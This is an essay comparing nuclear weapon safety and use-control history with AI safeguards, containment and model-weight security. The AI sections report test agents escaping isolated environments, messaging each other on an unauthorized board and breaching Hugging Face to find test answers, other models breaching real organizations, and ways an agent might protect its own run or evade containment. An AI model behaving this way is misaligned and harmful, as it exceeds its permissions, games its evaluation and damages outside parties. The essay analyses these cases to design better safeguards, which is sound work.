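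As another rough illustration, suppose the outer layers stopped 99 of every 100 such attacks and missed the rest independently of how the model behaved. An attack would then get through in about 0.3 percent of runs like AISI's, or 1 percent if the model attempted an attack every time. The outer layers would cut the risk a hundredfold, and the model's restraint would cut what remained to less than a third. A fuze analyst would ignore that restraint, as with software in a fault tree, and ask whether the other layers were enough.

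AISI suggests that sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment) and monitoring may also be needed. A sandbox is the closest thing here to a fuze's mechanical barrier, because it limits what the agent can reach regardless of how the agent behaves. A steel barrier doesn't weaken when the software next to it improves, but AISI warns that sandboxes could become less reliable as models get better at escaping them.

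The capabilities being restricted are also growing. By December 2026 AISI had tested Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its hardest simulated company network, again with safeguards disabled. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the older Astra took control of the target systems in all 11 completed runs and the successor in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A setup error gave the models more access than AISI intended, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no security team was defending the network. A successful run by the newer model typically cost only $168. As models become more capable, a single miss by the safeguards can do more harm, so a miss rate that was acceptable for last year's model may be too high for a newer one.

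### How far the comparison holds

The fuze criteria are useful mainly because a reviewer can apply them without knowing any failure rates. Applying them shows that Anthropic's two-stage filter does not work as two locks, that several layers depend on the same text, and that vetting tends to replace a content check instead of adding to it. A developer can act on each of these points, for instance by keeping strict content checks on vetted customers' requests that fall outside the work they applied to do. The AISI result also suggests that developers should assume a model's own restraint will fail, as fuze engineers assume software will.

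Critics can object that a fuze only has to distinguish a launch from an accident, which differ physically, while an AI safeguard has to judge a person's purpose. A defender and an attacker may send the same request, and there may be no signal that separates them. Nobody can support a figure as precise as one in a million against people who study the safeguards and adapt. This objection rules out borrowing the fuze standard's failure rates, but the questions about shared causes still apply.

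The comparison can also be unfair to AI safeguards, which can be faster to fix. An army that finds a defect in 200,000 stored fuzes has to locate and repair them one by one. A developer that hosts its own model can correct a classifier for every user at once, and OpenAI has a team on call around the clock to investigate new ways past its safeguards. A weaker safeguard may be tolerable if the developer can replace it quickly, but the developer first has to notice that it failed, and an attacker who gets past it has good reason not to report it.

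## Nuclear weapon safety in fires and crashes

The US fuze standard excludes nuclear weapons because they have their own protective devices. Engineers developed the most important of these after aircraft accidents in the 1960s, when they realized that a crash or fire can damage the safety devices too. AI developers faced a related problem in 2026, when models under test got out of environments meant to contain them.

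### From separate parts to sealed weapons

Crews kept the nuclear material in early nuclear bombs apart from the conventional explosive until shortly before use. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) calls this the ultimate in safety, since the weapon did not exist until somebody assembled it. In MIL-STD-882's order of precedence, this eliminated the hazard of an accidental nuclear explosion for as long as the parts stayed apart. When a bomber carrying a nuclear bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, there was no danger of a nuclear explosion.

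This arrangement became impractical during the Cold War because planners feared a surprise attack that would leave no time for assembly. In the late 1950s, designers therefore began sealing the nuclear material inside the weapon, and the Air Force kept part of its bomber force loaded and ready.

Senior officials were confident that this was safe, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", and an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Carl Carlson, a young physicist, was less confident. He was the main author of a 1959 study from Sandia, the laboratory that supplies the weapons' arming and firing systems. He concluded that weapons kept ready for use could not be absolutely safe, so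 safety was a matter of "playing percentages". He also warned that other countries or the US itself might mistake an accident for the start of a war.

### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 failed during an airborne alert flight near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out as the aircraft broke up. One landed nearly intact under its parachute, while the other fell freely and broke apart on impact.

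The bomb with the parachute came closer to a nuclear detonation. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out a pin that only the crew was supposed to remove. The bomb then went through most of the sequence for a real attack, which also begins with a fall from an aircraft, and produced a firing signal when it hit the ground. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1987 Sandia review that says no nuclear detonation followed only because the crew's cockpit switch was still set to safe.

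Several insiders found this alarming. Parker Jones, a government weapons expert, wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. In an internal Sandia film, engineers said such switches had operated by accident in about 30 other incidents. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told colleagues in 1963 that the country had escaped a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance".

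Maggelet (2013), the co-author of a book on nuclear weapons accidents, rejects this view. He argues on his blog that two more safety switches kept the parachuted bomb from detonating, and that neither bomb came close. He accepts that the cockpit-controlled switch had moved by accident in about three dozen incidents, but points out that the rest of the firing system was not ready in any of them.

Maggelet's point about the other incidents is not very reassuring about Goldsboro, where most of the rest of the sequence ran. His claim about the two extra switches matters more, but it conflicts with the 1987 review and with the engineers in the film, who said that all but one switch had operated. Sandia's engineers had no obvious reason to exaggerate their own bomb's weakness, so their account probably deserves more weight. Still, the remaining switch was in the safe position and worked. None of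 these sources gives a probability, and part of the dispute is over what "close" means.

The other bomb provides the best evidence that luck played a part. The impact turned the indicator on its safety switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts, so the bomb could not have fired. A crash that could move one bomb's switch might have moved the other's. The National Security Archive initially reported that the bomb with the broken switch had come closer to detonating, but corrected this two days later.

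Accounts also differ on whether the second bomb's conventional explosive went off. The Pentagon's official summary says that no explosion occurred, but the 1987 review reports that the explosive detonated on impact. Searchers never recovered one of the bomb's main parts, and the government bought the right to stop anyone from digging there.

Two later accidents released radioactive material. On 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain, killing seven crew members. According to Plummer and Greenwood, one of its four bombs came down on land and one in the sea, while the conventional explosive in the other two detonated and scattered radioactive material. The Archive's summary says that three bombs exploded, but Plummer and Greenwood's figure seems more reliable because they account for each bomb. On 21 January 1968, another B-52 crashed on the ice near the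 Thule air base in Greenland, killing one crew member, and fire destroyed all four of its weapons. Both accidents required major cleanups, and the United States ended its nuclear-armed airborne alert flights in 1968.

### The criteria of 1968

Palomares and Thule led officials to review their safety rules. In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's committee for dealing with the civilian weapons agency, set numerical limits that the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints:

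| Situation | Limit |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before the signal that prepares the weapon for use | 1 in 1 billion chance of a premature nuclear detonation per weapon lifetime |
| An accident, before the same signal | 1 in 1 million chance of a premature nuclear detonation per accident |
| The conventional explosive goes off at any one point | 1 in 1 million chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT |

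The first two limits allow a similar risk per year, although they look very different. Suppose a country has 10,000 weapons that each last 20 years. At one in a billion per weapon lifetime, the chance of a premature detonation in the stockpile is 1 in 100,000 over the 20 years, or 1 in 2 million a year. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents involving US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, roughly one a year. At that rate, the accident limit would allow a risk of about one in a million a year, or more if one crash exposed several weapons. This fits the review's aim, as reported by the Archive, of an annual risk of no more than one in a million for a stockpile of at least 10,000.

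Accidents need their own limit because the weapon's parts no longer behave as designed. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) defines abnormal environments, such as a burning aircraft, as those in which a weapon is expected to remain safe but not to remain fully reliable. Records of how often a switch fails in storage are of little use for predicting what it will do in such conditions.

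Engineers at first assumed that a fire would disable a weapon. They expected melting solder to break the circuits and a short circuit to turn the weapon into a dud, and they built these assumptions into elaborate computer models and fault trees. Tests later showed that burnt insulation and damaged circuit boards could create new paths for electricity, and that one short circuit could lead to others. Plummer and Greenwood describe the basic mistake as expecting the accident itself to produce a safety device.

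The models had also covered only one kind of damage at a time. In December 1964 a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana, hit a concrete structure and caught fire, and parts of all five weapons burned. Because accidents can combine damage in this way, Donnell tells designers to assume that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity may all occur in the same accident, and in the worst possible order.

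### Strong links and weak links

By 1972, Sandia had developed an approach that made safety depend on a small part of the weapon designed to behave predictably. Designers put the components needed for a nuclear detonation inside an "exclusion region", a volume surrounded by barriers that keep out energy. Donnell calls this principle isolation, meaning the predictable separation of those components from any energy that could make them function.

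A perfect barrier would also make the weapon useless, so designers leave an opening and close it with a strong link, a rugged mechanical device that lets energy through only after it receives a particular signal. Sandia chooses the signal according to a second principle, incompatibility, which requires a signal that an accident will not produce by chance. Spray and Cooper's *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons* (1993) describes the signal's purpose as communicating an unambiguous intent to detonate.

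The signal is a pattern of pulses of two kinds, often 24 in a row. Random pulses would have a 1 in 2^24 chance, or about 1 in 17 million, of matching all 24. Damaged wiring doesn't produce pulses at random, however, so engineers also have to check that the pattern doesn't resemble anything a fire or a faulty circuit tends to produce. Most strong links also lock after one wrong pattern, and further signals cannot open them.

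Because no barrier survives every fire, the third principle, inoperability, requires that the weapon be unable to detonate by the time the barrier fails. A weak link is a component that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails early and permanently in an accident. Designers rely on basic physical properties, such as a low melting point, to make it fail. They try to place the weak link next to the strong link so that the same heat reaches both, and the weak link has to fail first.

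Suppose a loaded bomber catches fire on a runway. Insulation burns away and stray current reaches the bomb's outer circuits, but the strong links block the current because it does not carry the right pattern. As the temperature rises, the weak link melts. The barrier may fail some minutes later, but by then the bomb can no longer produce a nuclear explosion. Its conventional explosive could still go off and spread plutonium, which is why designers also want an insensitive explosive.

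Donnell calls the overall goal assured safety, which means that isolation holds until the weapon is irreversibly inoperable. Engineers need to show only that the weak link fails before the barrier in any fire or crash severe enough to threaten the barrier, so they don't have to predict the exact accident.

Weapons usually have two strong links, one that responds to a human command and one that responds to conditions matching the weapon's flight. The House committee's report puts the chance that a single strong link fails to isolate the weapon in an accident at less than one in a thousand. Two would therefore meet the limit of one in a million if they are independent, like a fuze's locks. Brewer's tutorial on Sandia's methods describes independence as having separate causes of failure, which designers try to achieve by using different types of mechanism. In an accident like Goldsboro, though,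 a long fall may expose the flight-sensing link to conditions much like those of a real attack, and safety would then depend more on the other link.

Engineers therefore want no single cause to be able to defeat both strong links, but they want anything that threatens a strong link to destroy the weak link too. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that in the first generation the weak link was not always close to the strong link, so an uneven fire might have reached the strong link first.

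### The Drell panel and the slow retrofit

The first weapon with strong and weak links entered service in 1977. A 1990 report for the House Armed Services Committee, by three physicists led by Sidney Drell, found that only 52 percent of the stockpile had these links. The rest did not meet the safety criteria then in force.

One of the worst cases was a short-range missile that the Air Force kept on bombers ready to take off. From 1974 onward, experts repeatedly warned that a fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber, might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear detonation. In May 1990, Energy Department officials told senators that all US weapons were safe, but the directors of the three weapons laboratories gave testimony that undercut this claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). The defense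 secretary took the missile off alert the next month, after the concerns had become public.

The Drell panel blamed priorities more than technology. The program for improving existing weapons had a limited budget and gave precedence to building new ones, and some old weapons stayed in service because their replacements were expected soon. The panel saw no technical reason to wait and considered the strong-link system fairly simple and cheap. That view may have been optimistic for some weapons. In 1998 Plummer and Greenwood reported that the oldest ones still had no strong links of this kind because there was little or no room for them.

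The panel also wanted to shift the burden of proof so that, in a dispute, officials would have to show that a weapon was safe rather than rely on a lack of evidence that it was unsafe. Sandia's reviewers had run into this problem in the mid-1970s, when they could not calculate the probability of a nuclear detonation in some kinds of accident for any weapon in the stockpile. Senior officials noted that no such detonation had ever happened and decided to study the matter further.

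The accident record was weak support for that decision. Even 32 accidents without a nuclear detonation show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the chance of a detonation per accident is below about 9 percent, a bound about 90,000 times the limit. In the earliest accidents, the nuclear material was often not in the bomb, so those accidents provide little evidence about sealed weapons.

Testing cannot close this gap because, as Donnell explains, realistic accident tests destroy expensive hardware and no number of them could cover every possible crash. The Drell panel saw "nothing magic" in figures like one in a million and cared more about whether anyone could be confident of meeting them. In *Communication techniques for safely transmitting and verifying unique signals* (1989), Cooper warned that improper use of unique signals could create "a false sense of complacency", partly because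 analysts tend to apply assumptions from normal conditions to accidents.

Others think the government has spent too much on nuclear weapon safety. The Los Alamos Study Group, which is critical of the weapons laboratories, argues in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that safety upgrades to these weapons prevent far less harm per dollar than other federal safety spending. It adds that, with a few possible exceptions, no nuclear weapon is known to have injured anyone in an accident. That seems to be wrong, because a list of accidents that a reader posted under Wellerstein's article includes a 1950 crash in California in which a bomb's conventional explosive went off in the fire and 19 people died. The cost argument is more serious, but it depends on the probability of a nuclear explosion near a city, which nobody can calculate well.

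### AI agents outside their test environments

For an AI agent, an abnormal environment would be any situation its developers did not plan for, such as a network connection that is open when it should be closed, or a task that is impossible to complete as specified. It is acceptable for the agent to fail at its task in these situations, as it is for a weapon to stop working in a fire, but the agent should not harm anyone.

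In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and an unreleased research model was the main cause. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July.

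OpenAI also asked the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior. Their review covered only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack after exchanging messages on an unauthorized board.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI said that they acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. Either way, they attacked Hugging Face to do better on the test.

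OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued something other than what their developers wanted) as of security. The behavior had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or did not act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. The Goldsboro switch also had a record of accidental operation, although some of those incidents may have happened after the crash.

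Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three Anthropic models had breached three real organizations in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

The sensors in the Goldsboro bomb could not distinguish an accidental fall from an attack. If a misconfigured evaluation leaves a real company's systems within reach, an agent instructed to attack practice targets may likewise be unable to tell the two apart from inside the test. Sandia solved the problem for weapons by requiring a signal that only a deliberate human action would produce. A developer could similarly block all outside connections by default and open one only after a person has approved that specific target.

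### Barriers against a system that searches

A fire heats whatever is nearby rather than searching for a way through a barrier, so the weapon stays safe if the barrier lasts longer than the weak link. Sandia requires safety features to be passive, meaning that they work without power or commands, and this is a good rule for AI test environments too. A computer with no connection to any outside network is safer than one whose software is supposed to refuse connections. Isolating the computer this way is the closest counterpart to keeping a bomb's nuclear material in a separate container.

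Incompatibility transfers less well to AI agents. The 1 in 17 million figure holds only if the source of the signal is random, and an agent that found the right pattern in a file could produce it on the first try. A password or approval code therefore protects a test environment only if the agent cannot obtain it. The strong link's limit of one try is still worth copying, because an evaluation that shut down at the first attempt to leave the environment would give an agent little chance to learn from failure.

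Such a shutdown could work like a weak link if it removed something the agent needs. For example, each test run might need a permit for computing power that expires every few minutes unless equipment outside the agent's control confirms that the environment is still sealed. If the confirmation stops, the run ends, and only a person can restart it. An alarm to an engineer would not be a weak link, because the agent can keep working while the engineer reads the message. MIL-STD-882 would rank it as a warning device.

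But an agent might protect its permit, as heat never protects a weak link, because the agent cannot finish the task if the run ends. Developers therefore have to keep the mechanism out of the agent's reach, but they may not know everything the agent can reach. This is harder with many agents, because one agent's discovery can help hundreds of others if they can exchange messages, much as one exploding bomb can set off a whole stack. An analysis that treats each agent as a separate trial would miss this, so developers should also test whether agents can communicate with one another.

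This comparison arguably ignores the developer's main advantage, which is that a developer can try to train a model, unlike a fire, to stay contained. This is worth doing, as OpenAI's conclusion about alignment implies. But the case against relying on a model's own restraint is even stronger during testing, because some tests are meant to find out whether the training has worked.

### Accepting the risk of a test

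MIL-STD-882E defines event risk as the risk of a hazard for a specified configuration of hardware and software during a particular event, such as a test or a demonstration. An official accepts this risk before a test firing, separately from any later decision to field the weapon.

The rule that a test needs its own risk acceptance suits AI evaluations, because a model under test often runs without safeguards that the public version has. A developer that followed the rule would record which safeguards were off and which networks the model could reach, estimate what might go wrong, and have a named person approve that exact setup. If there were any sign that models were breaking out, the developer would need a new estimate and approval.

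A signature would not have kept OpenAI's agents inside or corrected Anthropic's settings. A misconfigured evaluation runs in a different setup from the one that was approved, so engineers would also have to check the environment just before each test. Even then, outsiders would have little say. For High and Serious risks, 882E requires agreement from a representative of the system's future users, but not from the public. A fully approved test could have led to the same breach at Hugging Face without anyone asking the company whether it accepted the risk.

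## Permissive action links and the two-person rule

A strong link keeps a fire or crash from setting off a nuclear weapon, but it would not stop a crew that had everything it needed from using the weapon without orders. Use control is meant to prevent this. The best-known examples are the permissive action link, which is a coded lock, and the two-person rule, which forbids anyone from working alone on a nuclear weapon. AI developers have a similar problem with model weights, which an employee or an intruder could copy and run.

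### Safety, use control and "always/never"

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024), an instruction on nuclear weapons, sets separate standards for accidents and unauthorized acts. One is to prevent weapons from arming or launching inadvertently, in normal conditions and in credible accidents. Another is to prevent unauthorized access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to a weapon's loss or use. A bomb detonating in a burning aircraft is a safety failure, while a rogue crew arming and dropping the bomb is a failure of use control, even though every part of the bomb worked.

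A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise, a pair of demands that nuclear planners call "always/never". The Department of Energy, which is responsible for building the weapons, includes both demands in its rules on use control. They conflict much as safety and reliability do in a fuze, because any lock that stops a rogue crew can also stop a loyal one that has not received the code.

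The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines use control as measures that allow authorized use and "prevent or delay" unauthorized use. Delay alone can be enough if it gives guards time to get the weapon back.

### Locks for weapons in allied hands

By the early 1960s the United States had placed many nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, including some on allied aircraft that were ready to take off at short notice. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked whether the country had legally "lost possession" of the bombs on allied fighter-bombers, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a reprint of a National Security Archive text. Another concern was that front-line commanders might fire their weapons on their own initiative if a stronger army overran them.

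According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy also wondered whether the arrangements "actually conformed to law", and he and his national security adviser halted further shipments until plans for locks were under way. Sandia National Laboratories had already developed a lock in 1960.

Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to review the options. Wiesner's memorandum of 29 May 1962, attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), lists four possible aims in order of technical difficulty:

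| Aim of the lock | Wiesner's assessment |
|---|---|
| Stop one mentally disturbed person | Existing measures already did this at least in part, and the locks would probably be decisive |
| Meet the legal and political requirements of US control | Outside his review |
| Stop unauthorized use by US or allied forces in a crisis or in combat | The locks would deter it |
| Make a seized weapon unusable | Not fully achievable until a weapon could destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock |

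He also priced five programs. The smallest covered missiles in Turkey and Italy and the allied aircraft normally on alert, and would have cost about $3 million. The largest covered all weapons committed to NATO, including those of US forces and of naval aircraft in European waters, and would have cost about $23 million and taken until August 1964. On 6 June, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, Kennedy chose the largest program and ordered urgent research on better locks. The program had no hardware yet for the Davy Crockett, which was so small that a lock was hard to fit.

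A permissive action link prevents anyone from arming or firing a nuclear weapon until they enter an authorized code. Later versions also lock the user out after a few wrong codes, and custodians can disable some weapons in an emergency, such as an imminent theft.

### Military objections and the Minuteman codes

In his memorandum, Wiesner answered two objections commanders could reasonably raise. The first was that hastily developed locks might make the weapons less reliable, but he thought the equipment was too simple for that. The second was that a unit might not receive its code in time. Wiesner replied that any level of command could hold the code, and that if the American custodian beside the weapon held it, the weapon would be as ready as before.

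This made the locks easier to accept, but a unit that holds its own code can use its weapons without permission. How much a lock protects therefore depends on who has the code, which is also the subject of the fiercest dispute about these locks.

In August 1963 the Pentagon put off deciding whether to fit locks to Minuteman, its main land-based missile, until it had a feasibility report (Department of Defense, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). Minuteman did get a lock, but Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, said it was a formality for years. According to Blair (2015), crews before 1977 could launch only if a panel in their control center showed eight zeros, and all of them knew it. In Blair's account, quoted in the forum post *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, Robert McNamara, who had insisted on the locks as defense secretary,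 said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him this.

After lawmakers asked about the claim, the Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair supports his case with official documents. A 1973 technical manual gives eight zeros as the normal setting of the code switches, and he reports that the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. A declassified history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, describes a 1977 program to remove the enabling code from the control centers so that crews would receive it only with a launch order.

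The denial could be narrowly accurate if the zeros were just the resting position of the switches and the real code was stored elsewhere in the equipment. But according to the history, the code was in the control center, so crews did not need to get it from anyone. Blair has the better evidence on the question that matters for use control, because higher command could not rely on the lock to stop a crew that decided to launch.

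### Two people who can check each other

Blair says the 1977 change happened because the Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so the command decided to let one member nap during a shift. This would leave the other effectively alone with the launch controls, and withholding the code from the crew compensated for the loss of a second person's check. Blair adds that crews had already been sleeping on duty for years, against the rules.

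The rule they were breaking requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Both must know the task well enough to notice if the other takes a wrong or unauthorized step, so a guard who doesn't understand the procedure cannot serve as the second person. The U.S. Air Force calls this the Two-Person Concept and uses it against mistakes as well as sabotage.

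Two people who conspire can defeat the two-person rule, so the military also screens and monitors those who work with nuclear weapons. As with a fuze's two locks, the protection is much weaker if the two people are not independent. One might recruit the other, or both might share a grievance.

Screening also has limits. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* warns managers never to assume their staff are too loyal to become a threat. It cites a database in which guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

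### Six warheads that nobody missed

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 carried six nuclear warheads more than 1,400 miles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The pilots did not know about the warheads, which were inside cruise missiles that should have been unarmed.

The aircraft carried 12 missiles, six on a pylon under each wing. Staff at Minot had scheduled two pylons for the flight, then replaced one with another whose missiles had parts closer to expiring. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) found that the staff updated the movement plan but not the documents crews used for their daily work. Those documents still listed the original pylon, and nobody had removed its warheads.

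Four groups should have noticed the warheads. The crew that opened the storage building did not check the missiles properly, and the crew that towed them, the crew chief at the aircraft and the aircrew did not do their own checks as required. An officer on the B-52 inspected only the unarmed pylon, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. The missiles then sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours until a crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads. By then, no one had missed them for more than 36 hours, the chairman said at the hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008).

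No equipment failed. If each of the four checks had independently missed 1 in 100 armed pylons, all four would have missed only 1 in 100 million. But the groups all believed that the missiles were unarmed. That belief was a common cause, like the fuze's cracked housing, because it gave each group a reason to skip the check that would have corrected it.

The procedures had also weakened. To save time, tow crews had started hitching up the trailer during the first check, which was supposed to take about 45 minutes and finish before anything else began. Minot had once marked unarmed missiles with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force no longer required a signature each time bomber weapons changed hands, though it still did for the warheads of land-based missiles. Some crews did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload meant physically looking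 at it. Inspectors had not caught these changes.

At the hearing, an Air Force general said that there had never been an unsafe condition and that the weapons were always in the hands of airmen. The committee's chairman, Carl Levin, objected that this meant little if the pilots didn't know what they were carrying. A permissive action link would not have helped, because it stops people from using a weapon but doesn't stop them from moving it.

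The Air Force removed seven leaders from their posts and temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties. The Defense Science Board recommended bringing back signed transfers with serial numbers, storing nuclear weapons apart from other missiles, and requiring the wing commander's approval for any movement outside the storage area.

### When another check makes things worse

After a failure like Minot, it is tempting to add a fifth check. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, had already warned that such additions can backfire. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, was writing about plans to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He identified three ways in which extra guards could reduce security:

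- An added guard may be the cause of a shared failure, for example by helping terrorists from the inside.
- Each guard may do less because he expects the others to do the work, which Sagan calls social shirking.
- Managers who feel better protected may take greater risks, which he calls overcompensation.

The effect of shirking depends heavily on how much each extra guard weakens the rest. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that Sagan's example starts with one guard who is 75 percent effective and subtracts 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness for each guard added. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher, thinks it more plausible that each added guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion. If the guards act independently and one success is enough, the whole force has these chances of stopping an attack:

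| Guards | Subtract 15 points per added guard | Reduce by 15% per added guard | Reduce by 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

On Sagan's curve, a third guard does slight harm and a sixth makes the whole force useless. On Bunn's curves, more guards either keep helping or do little damage. Bunn notes that no public data show which curve is right, and he suggests collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. He also observes that Sagan offers a warning but does not recommend against hiring more guards.

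Bunn's other reply is that a larger force is more likely to include a traitor, but it also has enough people to apply the two-person rule and make sure that nobody does a critical job alone. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, whereas one among 20 probably would not be.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Shared failures could make added guards harmful, and shirking both wasted effort and made the shared failures worse. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire.

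Minot fits the first two mechanisms fairly well. The groups shared a false belief, and the later ones may have relied on the earlier ones. The Defense Science Board, though, puts more weight on eroded procedures and confusion about what those procedures required. A fifth group with the same paperwork would probably have made the same mistake. Comparing serial numbers with a separate record would have been better, because it does not depend on what the crew believes.

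### Second signatures for model weights

Several of these measures have counterparts for AI model weights, some already in use and others only proposed. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two-party authorization for access to its weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Outsiders have little means of checking this. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and how they review risks before using a model extensively inside the company, but it does not prescribe specific security measures.

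In 2024 the research organization RAND proposed five security levels for model weights. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Like Wiesner's four aims, the levels require a developer to specify which adversary it is trying to stop. Requiring two signatures may protect a company well against one dishonest employee but poorly against a foreign intelligence service that can steal the weights without anyone's approval.

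A second signature also adds little protection if the signer cannot recognize a bad request. An engineer who approves dozens of transfers a day may come to treat approval as a formality, as some crews at Minot treated "verify". To meet the nuclear rule, the approver would have to know what the requester is doing, why that work requires the weights, and what an improper request looks like.

If one copy of an AI model asks for access and another copy approves it, both may make the same mistake or respond to the same misleading text. Developers will still be tempted to give a model the job of approving requests, because it doesn't get tired. In the AISI test, Astra sometimes took an automated reply as permission to attack, which suggests that approvals for risky actions should come from a person the agent cannot imitate.

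Approval before a model is used inside the laboratory resembles the wing commander's approval for moving weapons out of storage. A review just before public release comes too late to prevent harm during testing or internal use, such as the harm to Hugging Face. A developer could borrow the Defense Science Board's remedies fairly directly by naming one official who may release a model from its restricted environment and keeping a signed record of every transfer. It could also store models with reduced safeguards apart from the ordinary versions, so that nobody runs them by mistake.

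### What a lock is worth when the item can be copied

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the capability without the developer's classifiers and identity checks, whereas a stolen bomb still has its lock. The thief can also make more copies, and the theft may be harder to notice. The Air Force counted every nuclear weapon in its custody after the Minot incident, but a similar count would not reveal that weights had been copied, because the developer would still have all of its own copies.

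Encryption helps protect weights in storage, because a stolen file is useless without the key. But the chips that run the model need the weights decrypted, and a thief who steals them in that form can use them without a code. A limit on wrong guesses also doesn't stop someone who can experiment on his own computers.

Developers can still delay a theft, which is part of what use control is supposed to do. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and at most ten gigabytes a day can leave the system, copying them out takes at least 100 days. The delay helps only if someone notices the theft within that time and the thief doesn't find a route that avoids the limit.

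The closest proposed equivalent to a permissive action link is a chip that runs only licensed work. If a model's weights could run only on such chips, a stolen copy would be of little use without a license. Permissive action links were easier to introduce because the government owned all the weapons it wanted to lock and could fit them within about two years for $23 million. Companies and governments around the world already own large numbers of AI chips without such locks, and a thief could use those. A thief who bought locked chips would also have physical possession of them and plenty of time to try to defeat the locks.

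Licensed chips would also bring back the always/never problem. If the licensing service failed, a hospital could lose a model it relied on, so customers would ask for longer licenses or ones they could renew themselves. Each concession would make the service more dependable but move the code closer to the user, as Wiesner's offer to the custodians did.

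## Weapons that worked as designed and hit the wrong target

Locks and fuzes control whether and when a weapon can fire, but not whether it is aimed at the right target. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The missiles worked in all three cases, but people and software had misidentified the aircraft on radar before they were fired.

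### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

Patriot is a mobile US Army system that shoots down aircraft, drones and missiles. It is still in demand, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) notes that some members of Congress have become interested in its cost and availability because of the conflicts in Iran and Ukraine.

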